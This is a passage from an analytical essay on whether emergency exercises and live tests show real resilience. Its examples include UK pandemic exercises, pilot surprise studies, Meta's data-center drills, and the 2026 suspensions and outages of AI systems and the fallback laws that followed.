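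By these signs, the evidence from Cygnus is mixed. An official complained about resources well before Yellowhammer reached its height, and people who only want the appearance of a program don't usually ask for more staff to carry it out. But the ministerial committee that had asked for the work never met again to check on it, and much of what the government produced was guidance and plans. Exercise Alice fits neither theory well. A briefing paper takes few resources to produce and is purely a document, so both theories predict that somebody would have written it. A better explanation for its absence is that nobody was responsible for writing it.

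Records of closed findings can also mislead. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that some officials used jargon and euphemism to hide unfinished tasks. A manager whose bonus depends on closing findings has the same incentive to make results look good as a guard whose company needs to win a mock attack. The manager can close findings too early or persuade the evaluators to write easier ones. An outsider should therefore choose a sample of closed findings and test them again.

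A recommendation marked "closed" may still require action. By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) had given that status to a recommendation that it report to Parliament on its preparedness at least every three years, which is an ongoing duty.

### Exercise Pegasus

British practice has changed since Cygnus, at least on paper. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of each exercise, and an action plan within six months setting out who will do what. The UK Government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* also gives three months as the ideal for a report and treats identifying a lesson and deciding its priority as separate steps.

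Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first large test of these promises. Ministers said it was the largest pandemic simulation in British history and involved every government department (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The players faced a new enterovirus that had spread from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness. Over three main days in September and October, the players dealt with the virus's emergence, containment and mitigation, so Pegasus included the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped.

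A minister said in a written answer that the live part ended on November 5, 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Disease Control*, 2025). In January 2026 another minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer and a report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That puts the report about a year after the first three phases. The people who have to repair faults found in September 2025 need to know about them sooner, even if the government can argue that the three months begin only when the recovery phase ends.

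The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses some early findings and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials had failed to update after Cygnus. According to the trade magazine National Health Executive, the new strategy's measures include better services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies, and a draft bill covering all kinds of pandemic.

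Those measures address real gaps from 2020, but until the full report appears, outsiders can't tell which measures respond to findings from Pegasus or which findings have no measure. The bill is the easiest item to finish, as it was after Cygnus. A laboratory network takes longer and costs more, and the only way to know whether it can expand is to send it a very large number of samples. If the government keeps to the three-year cycle, the next national exercise is due by autumn 2028, and its planners could begin by retesting whatever failed in Pegasus.

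## Whether surprise and live testing of the whole system give truer results

Even an organization willing to repair its faults needs an exercise that can find them. Critics of easy exercises usually propose giving no warning, or testing the whole real system instead of a part or a model of it. Whether either change would help depends on why organizations pass exercises that test capabilities they lack.

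Keeping the date secret should expose special preparation, such as the extra guards that managers reportedly held on stand-by at Y-12, but it would not reveal that an honest exercise tests the wrong thing. Origin's soft start at Quarantine would have worked even without warning, whereas a live run of the real restart sequence would have tripped the breaker. If exercises are mainly symbols, organizations will probably avoid both surprise and live testing, since either could make them fail in front of witnesses. If organizations ignore findings, a harder exercise will reveal more problems but will not get them fixed.

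### Pilots who knew what was coming

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. In 2013, NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on the same emergencies with and without warning. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form they knew from training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the form was unfamiliar, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

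All 18 pilots passed the familiar version, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for restart tests. The more serious problem is that a check everybody passes can't distinguish pilots who would cope with an unfamiliar version from those who wouldn't.

The unfamiliar emergencies surprised the pilots in two ways. The pilots didn't know when the trouble would start, and they had to work out what it was from signs they hadn't practiced reading. Geven thought that training overlooked the second kind of surprise, and that people have to learn to recognize an emergency in its different forms. Organizers of exercises can control the two separately. An unannounced fire drill with the usual alarm surprises people about the time but doesn't require them to work out what is happening.

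Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, pointed out that Casner's team had not reported checking whether its pilots were surprised. In their own experiment, they did check, and they kept the emergency identical. They put 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, in a moving simulator in the Netherlands. The emergency was a stall, in which the air meets the wings at too steep an angle and the wings lose lift. The pilot has to push the nose down, which most people would not want to do in a falling aircraft.

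The pilots first practiced recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls, with feedback from an instructor. They then faced one more stall on each of two flights. On one flight, the researchers told them it would come when they crossed a landmark. On the other, the pilots believed the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion. The researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttle levers, and while they were looking at it, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off their airspeed in five seconds. Some pilots faced the surprise stall first and others the expected one, so that practice would not favor either condition.

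The researchers used the simulator's data to score four parts of the stall recovery. Pilots were supposed to switch off the automatic throttle before touching the other controls, and to begin by pushing the nose down rather than correcting the roll. They were also supposed to respond within two seconds whenever the control column shook to warn of a stall, and to use the trim, which adjusts the tail, to help keep the nose down. Pilots followed this procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them.

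The pilots had practiced stalls shortly beforehand, so a lack of recent training can't explain the difference. Distraction might explain some of it, because a pilot reading a sickness scale will notice a falling airspeed later than one watching the instruments. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of surprise and distraction, which also occur together in many real emergencies. It also scored how closely pilots followed a procedure, and a pilot can do the steps in the wrong order and still save the aircraft.

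Training can reduce the effect. Landman (2018) reports that pilots whose training was more varied and unpredictable handled an unexpected situation better than a comparison group, but did no better in the control tests. An examiner who had only the control tests would have rated the two kinds of training equally good.

In the doctoral dissertation *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, Gillen (2016) tested 40 volunteer two-pilot crews from a large American airline. Every second crew first had a briefing and simulator practice on handling a sudden, unusual event. All the crews then flew an emergency that nobody had described to them. Some had to break off a landing at low altitude with little fuel left, and others lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and then heard an engine fire bell.

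The trained crews flew significantly better than the others, although they had practiced on different scenarios from the ones in the test. They had apparently learned a general skill rather than memorized responses. All 40 crews had just finished their regular recurrent training, so the others weren't out of practice. The regular course had taught them less of this skill.

### When a harder test is no better

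These experiments show that surprise lowers scores. That doesn't by itself make a surprise test more accurate, because a capable team can also have a bad first minute. In the formula for what a pass proves, *s* is the share of capable organizations that pass and *f* the share of incapable ones. If the odds are even beforehand, the probability that an organization is capable after it passes is

*s* / (*s* + *f*)

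so only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters. In the easy exercise from earlier, with pass rates of 95% and 80%, a pass raised that probability only to 54%. Suppose that holding the exercise without notice lowers the two pass rates to 85% and 40%. A pass now raises the probability to 68%. But if the surprise is so confusing that only 48% of capable organizations pass, the figure is almost the same as for the easy exercise, and the organizers have made everyone's day worse for almost nothing. (These numbers are again illustrative.)

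Standard scenarios let an examiner compare pilots fairly. If every pilot faces the same engine failure, one who loses his license can't complain that a colleague got an easier test. An examiner who also wants surprise could draw each pilot's emergency from a set of scenarios that other pilots have already flown. Everyone would then know how hard each scenario is, without candidates knowing which one they will get.

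### Inspections without an appointment

Flying a stalled aircraft is a skill that people use under stress, within seconds. Many exercises and inspections also examine things that change little from week to week, such as the number of beds in a ward or the capacity of a pump, and surprise should matter less for these. A manager with a week's notice can change the roster but can't build an operating theater. Longer notice allows more changes, so it helps organizers to estimate how much of what the exercise measures could change before it takes place.

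Hospital inspections also show a limit to what surprise can do. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. A 2017 study by Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena covered older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program, at nearly 2,000 hospitals. It compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. About 7.0% of the first group died within 30 days, against 7.2% of the second. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 800 admissions during inspection weeks.

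That difference is small and barely reached statistical significance. But staff couldn't have prepared for an inspection whose date they didn't know, so a likely explanation is that they were more careful while inspectors were in the building. If so, the inspectors saw slightly better care than patients had received the week before. Secrecy prevents special preparation, but once an inspection or exercise begins, people know they are being watched, and if it lasts several days they have time to adjust.

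### Emptying a data center every week

Internet companies can test their fallbacks on live systems because other data centers can take over the work of the one they switch off. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook did this and contrasts its weekly tests with Google's DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) and Amazon's GameDay, annual drills that last several days. In these drills, engineers disconnect or shut down one or more whole data centers, and staff practice everything from noticing the failure and calling in the right people to restoring the service.

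Facebook's more frequent test, the drain test, diverted users' requests and much of the internal traffic away from one data center as if it were failing. Engineers ran several a week, choosing the data center tested least recently and varying the time of day and the length of the test. Every quarter they also ran a "storm" test, which went further by stopping all communication between services in one data center and those in the rest, halting the copying of data, and isolating the site from the network.

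Facebook's first drain tests covered only web servers. They took more than ten hours, with many interruptions as engineers found unrecorded dependencies between services. In one test, engineers restored web traffic at minute 55 while a service it depended on was still off. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic until an operator restored that service at minute 375. Facebook then added the dependency to its written procedure. After years of such corrections, it could move all user traffic out of any data center in less than 40 minutes.

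Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that these tests confirmed how services depended on one another better than log analysis did. That supports the suspicion, raised by the restart failure in South Australia, that comparing documents will miss some faults. Facebook also avoided Quarantine's mistake by using the same written procedures in tests and in real failures. In an emergency, though, operators may skip some precautions to save time, so Facebook ran separate experiments in which engineers deliberately broke some of the less critical rules to see what happened.

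The paper also reports times from both drills and real failures, which is rare in the study of exercises. A drill emptied a typical web service in about ten minutes, and Facebook's main web traffic took about ten minutes to move during a real loss of a data center. When cut cables removed more than 85% of another center's network capacity, operators moved most user traffic in about 17 minutes and everything else within about an hour and a half. In these cases, the drills gave a fair idea of what would happen. But the engineers who built the system chose which cases to publish, and they had used it in more than 100 incidents.

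Some of the benefit came from testing so often. More frequent tests do little for a restart unit that rarely develops faults, but Facebook's programmers changed its software constantly, so new faults appeared much faster. When faults are frequent, the average probability that at least one is present is no longer close to λ*T*/2. If each test finds all the faults and engineers repair them at once, it is

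1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

where λ is again the rate at which faults appear and *T* the time between tests. Suppose that a new, unrecorded connection appears once a month on average. With a yearly test, the procedure contains at least one such fault about 92% of the time. With a weekly test, the figure is about 11%. An annual exercise is therefore nearly worthless as a certificate for a system that changes every week, even if it is flawless on the day.

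Weekly tests still missed some problems. After a real network failure, a storage service copied the data it had missed at more than ten times the normal rate, which filled the network and delayed other services. A drain test that leaves copying switched on can't reveal this problem, and a storm test can only if it lasts long enough for a large backlog to build up.

### The day every data center went offline

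Moving traffic away from a failing data center works only if a healthy one can take it. Veeraraghavan and colleagues wrote that they assumed a disaster would affect only a fraction of Facebook's infrastructure. They considered this reasonable because hurricanes and earthquakes are local and because Facebook introduced software changes in one place at a time.

On October 4, 2021, a command that engineers issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. Communications of the ACM traces the accident to a bug in an audit tool. Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, were still running but could no longer reach the data centers, so they stopped advertising their own addresses. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for more than six hours, according to a 2023 account on the engineering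 site @Scale.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach any internal systems, including the ones they needed to diagnose the outage, because those systems depended on the network that had failed. They had to go to the data centers in person. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* quotes the company's explanation that the buildings are hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access. These are sensible protections against intruders. A drill that isolated one data center would not have shown how much they delay a repair when every center is cut off, because staff could still have used their tools from elsewhere.

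The restart went much better. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the software. Meta's *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (2021) credits the company's storm drills with giving engineers the experience to manage the rising load, and says services returned without further systemwide failures. It adds that no drill had simulated the loss of the company's global backbone, the network that links the data centers.

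In the same outage, the part that engineers had rehearsed went well, and the part they hadn't rehearsed took hours. This is one case, and the company is describing its own success, but it shows that what counts as "the whole system" depends on where somebody draws the boundary. The quarterly storm tested a single data center end to end, but it was only a component test for a company whose data centers all relied on one network. An unannounced drill at one data center would not have helped, since it too would have left the backbone running.

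### Cutting the power to a whole region

The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, has since taken its live tests further, though in a different direction. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes an exercise in which engineers take no protective steps before cutting the electricity to an entire region, a group of data centers that share power and network connections. Earlier plans had relied partly on warning, such as the roughly one week's notice Facebook had of Hurricane Florence in 2018, but a power fault gives none.

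A region is typically 50 to 60 times as large as the parts whose failure Meta had tested before, and the larger scale brought new problems. Millions of services have to start at once and find one another. Twine, the software that starts them, is itself made up of services that need starting, so a hidden circular dependency could prevent the region from starting. Engineers now test for such dependencies before releasing new software, and have built a separate kit to start Twine if one gets through.

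Meta also encountered a fault it calls the "boomerang". The signal that shuts services down when the power fails was also shutting down the software that manages the shutdown, so some services never received the signal. Meta changed that software to ignore shutdown signals caused by power failures.

Meta worked up to this test in stages. It began with regions that were not yet in use and "shadow" copies of working ones, then moved to its newest and smallest working regions, and finally switched off large regions that held important data and AI workloads. It decided beforehand that it would accept short-lived errors and a limited number of broken server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to a building or lasting trouble outside the region.

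The exercise tests how equipment handles a surprise power cut more than how staff do. Engineers wait before moving work away from the region that lost power, and they set the wait to match the usual response time in real incidents. This makes the equipment test more realistic, but it assumes how fast staff would react to an unexpected power cut instead of measuring it. These exercises have mostly tested storage and databases. Meta is still working toward cutting power to a region while it is serving live user traffic.

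| Type of test | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | One part, possibly under heavy load | The connections between parts |
| Weekly drain test | Users' traffic and the procedure for moving it | A complete shutdown of the site |
| Quarterly storm test | Isolation of a data center and the restart afterward | Loss of the network that joins all the centers |
| Sudden power cut to a region | Instant failure at full scale, and a restart from nothing | Staff reaction time and, so far, most live user traffic |

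### The case for testing parts

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a program called CI Fortify for power companies, water utilities and other operators of essential services. It asks them to prepare to cut themselves off from outside networks during a cyberattack, keep a minimum service running, and then recover. It also asks them to plan for losing the internet, telephones, cloud services and outside suppliers. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Matthew Rogers, a CISA specialist in industrial control systems, warned operators at an event on September 21 against trusting "short, isolated little tests". He said "you just don't know" until you test the whole system.

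Rogers was giving a professional judgment, not reporting a result. CISA and its partner agencies abroad are now assessing how well organizations can isolate and recover their systems, and their findings could provide some evidence if they publish them. Rogers also told operators that they could start small, for instance by checking whether employees can reach one another by backup methods, which seems to conflict with his other advice. The two are compatible if the small test is a step toward a larger one, but not if an operator repeats the small test every year and reports that it has tested its fallback.

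Most operators of essential services don't have Meta's spare capacity. Facebook could switch off a data center because the others had room for its users, but Veeraraghavan and colleagues warned that even there a shortage of capacity could turn a drain into a chain of failures. A state has only one power grid. The operator could test a black start completely only by cutting off power to its own customers, including people on ventilators at home. The test would do about as much harm as the disaster it imitates, so it would be justified only if it prevented something worse, such as a restart that dragged on for days.

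A live test can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. On April 26, 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether, after a loss of outside power, a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The grid controller had delayed the test for hours, so a night shift that was less prepared for it had to run it. The reactor's power dropped far below the planned level, but the staff continued with several safety systems switched off, and the reactor exploded.

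Chernobyl is a weaker argument against end-to-end tests than it first appears, because the staff were testing only one link in the fallback, which by the usual definition is a component test. The test was dangerous because they ran it on a live reactor in a state the planners had not intended, and because design flaws made the reactor unstable at low power. The lesson is that a reactor test needs a rule for when to stop, which the shift can't override to finish on time. Facebook's software applies a similar rule to drains, checking before each step that services are healthy and pausing the drain if they aren't.

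Testing parts separately has advantages besides safety. An engineer can push a single pump or relay to its limit on a bench, which nobody would risk with the whole station. Engineers can also see at once which part failed, whereas Veeraraghavan and colleagues had to trace faults through hundreds of services. A sensible program uses component tests to remove simple faults, such as a flat battery, before they can spoil a rare and expensive live test.

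Testing in stages keeps some of both advantages. Meta's engineers learned a great deal from small regions before they risked a large one. But some faults appear only at a larger scale, so each step up is a new test rather than a confirmation of the last. An operator that stops partway, as a grid company usually must, should claim only what it has tested, such as the ability to energize one particular line from one power station.

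### Matching results with real emergencies

The evidence for surprise comes mostly from simulators, and the evidence for live testing comes mostly from companies describing their own systems. To find out which exercises give truer results, researchers would need to compare each organization's exercise results with its later performance in real emergencies. If unannounced exercises give truer results, they should predict that performance more accurately than announced ones. The same method could show whether live tests of the whole system predict it better than component tests.

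Researchers have compared hospital accreditation with patient outcomes, although accreditation measures everyday care rather than emergencies. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 such studies. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. In some of these studies, hospitals that complied well with the standards had significantly lower death rates than those that complied poorly, but other studies found no such relationship. Good hospitals may also be good at both inspections and medicine, so even a clear relationship would not show that inspection had improved care. This matters less when judging an exercise as a certificate, because a test can predict performance accurately without improving it.

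The main obstacle is the small number of real emergencies. Suppose organizations that pass an ordinary exercise fail in 20% of later emergencies, and those that pass a surprise exercise fail in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 real emergencies in each group. Region-wide blackouts are far too rare to provide that many.

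Other fields could supply the numbers within a few years. Facebook had used its procedures in more than 100 incidents by 2018, hospitals start their standby generators whenever the local supply fails, and airlines record data from every flight. A hospital group could randomly choose which sites get warning of a generator test and which have to run real wards on the generator, then log what happens in the next power cut. The log would have to include power cuts that went smoothly, because failures alone can't show which kind of test best predicted performance.

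## Withdrawals of AI systems so far and what laws require of a fallback

Losing an AI system, like a drill, can show whether an organization can manage without it. In 2026 many organizations lost a system they were using because of a government order, a technical failure or a contract dispute. These losses were unscripted, so they are some of the best available evidence on whether fallbacks exist. In most known cases, though, users switched to another AI model, which can keep the work going but doesn't show whether people could have done it.

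### The order that took two Claude models offline

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, in June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public with extra safeguards, while only selected organizations could use Mythos 5. A few days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

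According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. The off switch worked, but it couldn't limit the shutdown to the users the order covered.

The suspension covered Anthropic's website, partner platforms such as AWS Bedrock, and the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30. Some American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

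Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout the suspension. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written by lawyers in the National Law Review, advised companies to find any software that called the suspended models and disable or reroute it. It warned especially about software that adopts the newest model automatically, which could leave a company dependent on a model that nobody there had chosen.

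The suspension was sudden, but it was an easy test of fallbacks because the models were only days old, and whoever or whatever had done the work the week before was probably still available. A company that rerouted its software to Opus 4.8 learned that it could replace one Anthropic model with another, but not what would happen if it lost access to all of Anthropic's models. None of these accounts records how many companies had built Fable 5 into their work, how many services stopped, or whether anyone handed a task back to employees.

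### When three providers failed on the same morning

A company can protect itself against losing one AI provider by paying for a second. But on the morning of September 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

Grok failed first, at about 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, going by the start time in ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. ChatGPT followed at 10:58, and Claude had trouble around the same time. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* takes its figure from Downdetector, which collects users' complaints. ChatGPT users lost 15 components, including login, search and image generation. At Anthropic, errors rose on several models, including Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. A company that had fallen back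 on Opus 4.8 in June might therefore have been unable to rely on it in September.

Services began to recover before noon, according to *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026). Anthropic resolved its outage by about 12:15 p.m., and all three services were fully back by 3:38 p.m.

OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it said it fixed within about an hour. SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing center in Memphis. Anthropic said it had found the problem and deployed a fix. The companies identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures overlapped by coincidence or because of a dependency that outsiders can't see.

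A shared dependency would weaken the case for paying several providers, just as the Texas freeze weakened the case for having several restart units. Suppose each of the three services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. On September 3 their outages overlapped for roughly an hour, which is more than independent failures would produce in a century on average. This suggests that the failures are not independent but doesn't prove it, because the outages were partial and the 1% is only illustrative. The services could also fail together without sharing any equipment if users who couldn't reach one all moved to another and overloaded it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

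Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems that morning, which the company blamed on the trouble at Grok and Claude. Having several suppliers did not keep Cursor's service running normally, at least when two of them failed at the same time.

The reports record complaints and error rates, not lost work. Many people probably waited, which is an adequate fallback for an hour if nothing urgent depends on the answer. An outage this short can't show whether a company has the staff to continue for a week without the system.

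### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The clearest report of people taking work back from an AI system comes from the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline to phase out Claude, and the department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

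At the time, Claude was the only AI model on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The memo, dated March 6, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Commanders could request an exemption only for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists". A commander who did so would in effect admit that the unit had no fallback, so a list of these requests would be more informative than most exercise reports. The press accounts don't include the number of requests.

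Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March 19, quotes an official as saying that staff were now doing some of Claude's tasks, including searching large sets of data, by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. People did take over this work, but the official gave no figures for how much longer it took them, how many mistakes they made, or how much of it they dropped.

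Other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and some prepared to return to Claude in case the dispute ended. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer said that even starting the changeover in the military operations against Iran would take more than a month.

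For most of the work, the department switched to other AI models. On August 31 it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He also said that Maven, the platform the military uses to organize intelligence and find targets, had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

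The department announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. But people familiar with its work told the BBC that it was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of the BBC's story, also describes Claude as embedded in Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, although the BBC's sources didn't make clear when Claude was used inside Maven. Michael had an interest in describing the change as smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude.

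The change-over was faster than Saunders had expected, but it is little evidence of how the department would cope with a sudden loss. The department kept Claude running while it prepared the alternatives, much as Origin's soft start at Quarantine raised the voltage gradually. If Claude had disappeared from the classified networks overnight in March, as Fable 5 did in June, staff would have had no other model on those networks to switch to, only their spreadsheets and what they remembered of the old way of working.

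Nobody knows how many people that would have taken. One official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. If that were typical, an office that relied on Claude's speed would need 12 times the staff hours to do the same work without it. The comparison is one person's impression, probably based on tasks that suit Claude well.

Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and his remedy is to have several. That protects the department if it quarrels with one supplier or if one falls behind, but it gives much less protection on a morning like September 3.

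MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, although a judge in California had sided with Anthropic in August over broader restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

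### Whether people keep the skill

People can take work back from an AI system only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done with the AI off at four Polish centers.

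The centers had introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. Afterward they did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. Budzyń's team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

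Before they began using the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After they began using it, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it, or 22.4%. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients than they did before.

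But the study can't show that the AI was the cause, because other things may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a specialist in medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and busier doctors may look less carefully.

In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. If lost skill were the only change, the examinations with AI should have done at least as well as the old ones. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed too, or perhaps doctors who expected help searched less thoroughly even when they had it. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance. A stronger study would introduce the AI at some randomly chosen centers and compare them with the others over the same months.

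If the finding holds up, it is bad news for fallbacks that depend on people. These doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, and they had used it for only three months. In a bank where AI decides what to do about every suspicious payment, the analysts may get no practice. Other skills may fade faster or more slowly than spotting growths on a moving image. But an organization that tested its staff just before it introduced an AI system can't assume that they would still pass a year later.

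### Montana drops its fallback requirement

Montana's legislature came close to requiring a fallback by law. The version of its *Right to Compute Act* (2025) that Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced applied to power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure fully or partly controlled by AI. The organization using the AI would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt.

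Another clause required deployers to "implement, annually review, and test" a risk management policy. The policy had to include a fallback that would let the facility keep operating without the AI system.

This would have covered both stopping the AI and carrying on without it, but it left gaps. A "reasonable" time could mean anything from a minute to a month, and the text set no level of service the facility had to maintain. A deployer might also have claimed to have tested its policy after only discussing it at a tabletop exercise. The clause on continued operation ruled out only the AI system being withdrawn, so another AI could have taken over the work, provided people could take control, as the earlier clause required.

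None of this was in the amended bill that Governor Greg Gianforte signed on April 16, 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes how lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement. The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a deployer to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that "considers" a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The deployer can develop the policy after it starts using the AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

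The enacted section doesn't mention a fallback, a test or human control. It also covers fewer systems. Under the final text published by the Montana Legislature, the AI must make a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define, or be a substantial factor in one. The act exempts systems for narrow procedural tasks, cybersecurity technology and antifraud technology, so it would not cover software that blocks suspicious payments.

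The act was mainly meant to limit government restrictions on computing, so a strict duty on users of AI was a poor fit. Zolnikov told a reporter that most states were going the wrong way because of "fear-mongering". The policies may still do some good, since NIST's framework recommends having ways to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system, and a conscientious deployer who reads it may go on to test a fallback. But a deployer who considers the recommendation and doesn't follow it might still comply, and its policy could easily become a fantasy document in Clarke's sense.

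### Stopping a model or keeping a service running

American kill-switch bills, including those of 2026, deal with stopping a model rather than continuing the work it did. An influential earlier bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" and to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not have required their customers to prepare for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law on large AI models that California enacted a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

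The suspension of Fable 5 shows that complying with a kill-switch law would prove little about fallbacks. Anthropic switched off the model for all its customers at short notice, which is roughly what such a law requires of a developer, but each customer was responsible for coping without it. A reliable kill switch is still worth having if a model is dangerous, and a law can reasonably address that separately.

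Financial regulators focus on the service rather than the technology behind it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. They must test their continuity and recovery plans for computer systems at least once a year and set a recovery-time target for each function. They also need a "sufficiently tested" exit plan for outside technology services that support important functions. DORA defines these services broadly enough that a rented AI model should normally count.

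A firm's exit plan under DORA can move the work to another provider or bring it back in-house. A bank could therefore satisfy the rule by replacing one AI model with another, without hiring any more analysts. Such a plan is sensible for a contract dispute, when there is time to move, but it would not have helped much on September 3 if the replacement was down as well.

British rules come closer to requiring a result. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority make banks, insurers and certain other firms identify the services whose failure would seriously harm customers or markets. For each service, the firm sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it could accept, usually with a time limit. Since March 31, 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

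Suppose the bank's AI settles 20,000 suspicious payments a day, and the bank's limit is to delay no payment by more than one day. If the AI becomes unavailable and the bank has only a dozen analysts who can each settle 100 payments a day, they will clear 1,200 on the first day and leave 18,800 waiting. The bank would break its limit by the second day, whether the cause was an export order, a routing error or a contract dispute, so the rules can cover this failure without mentioning AI.

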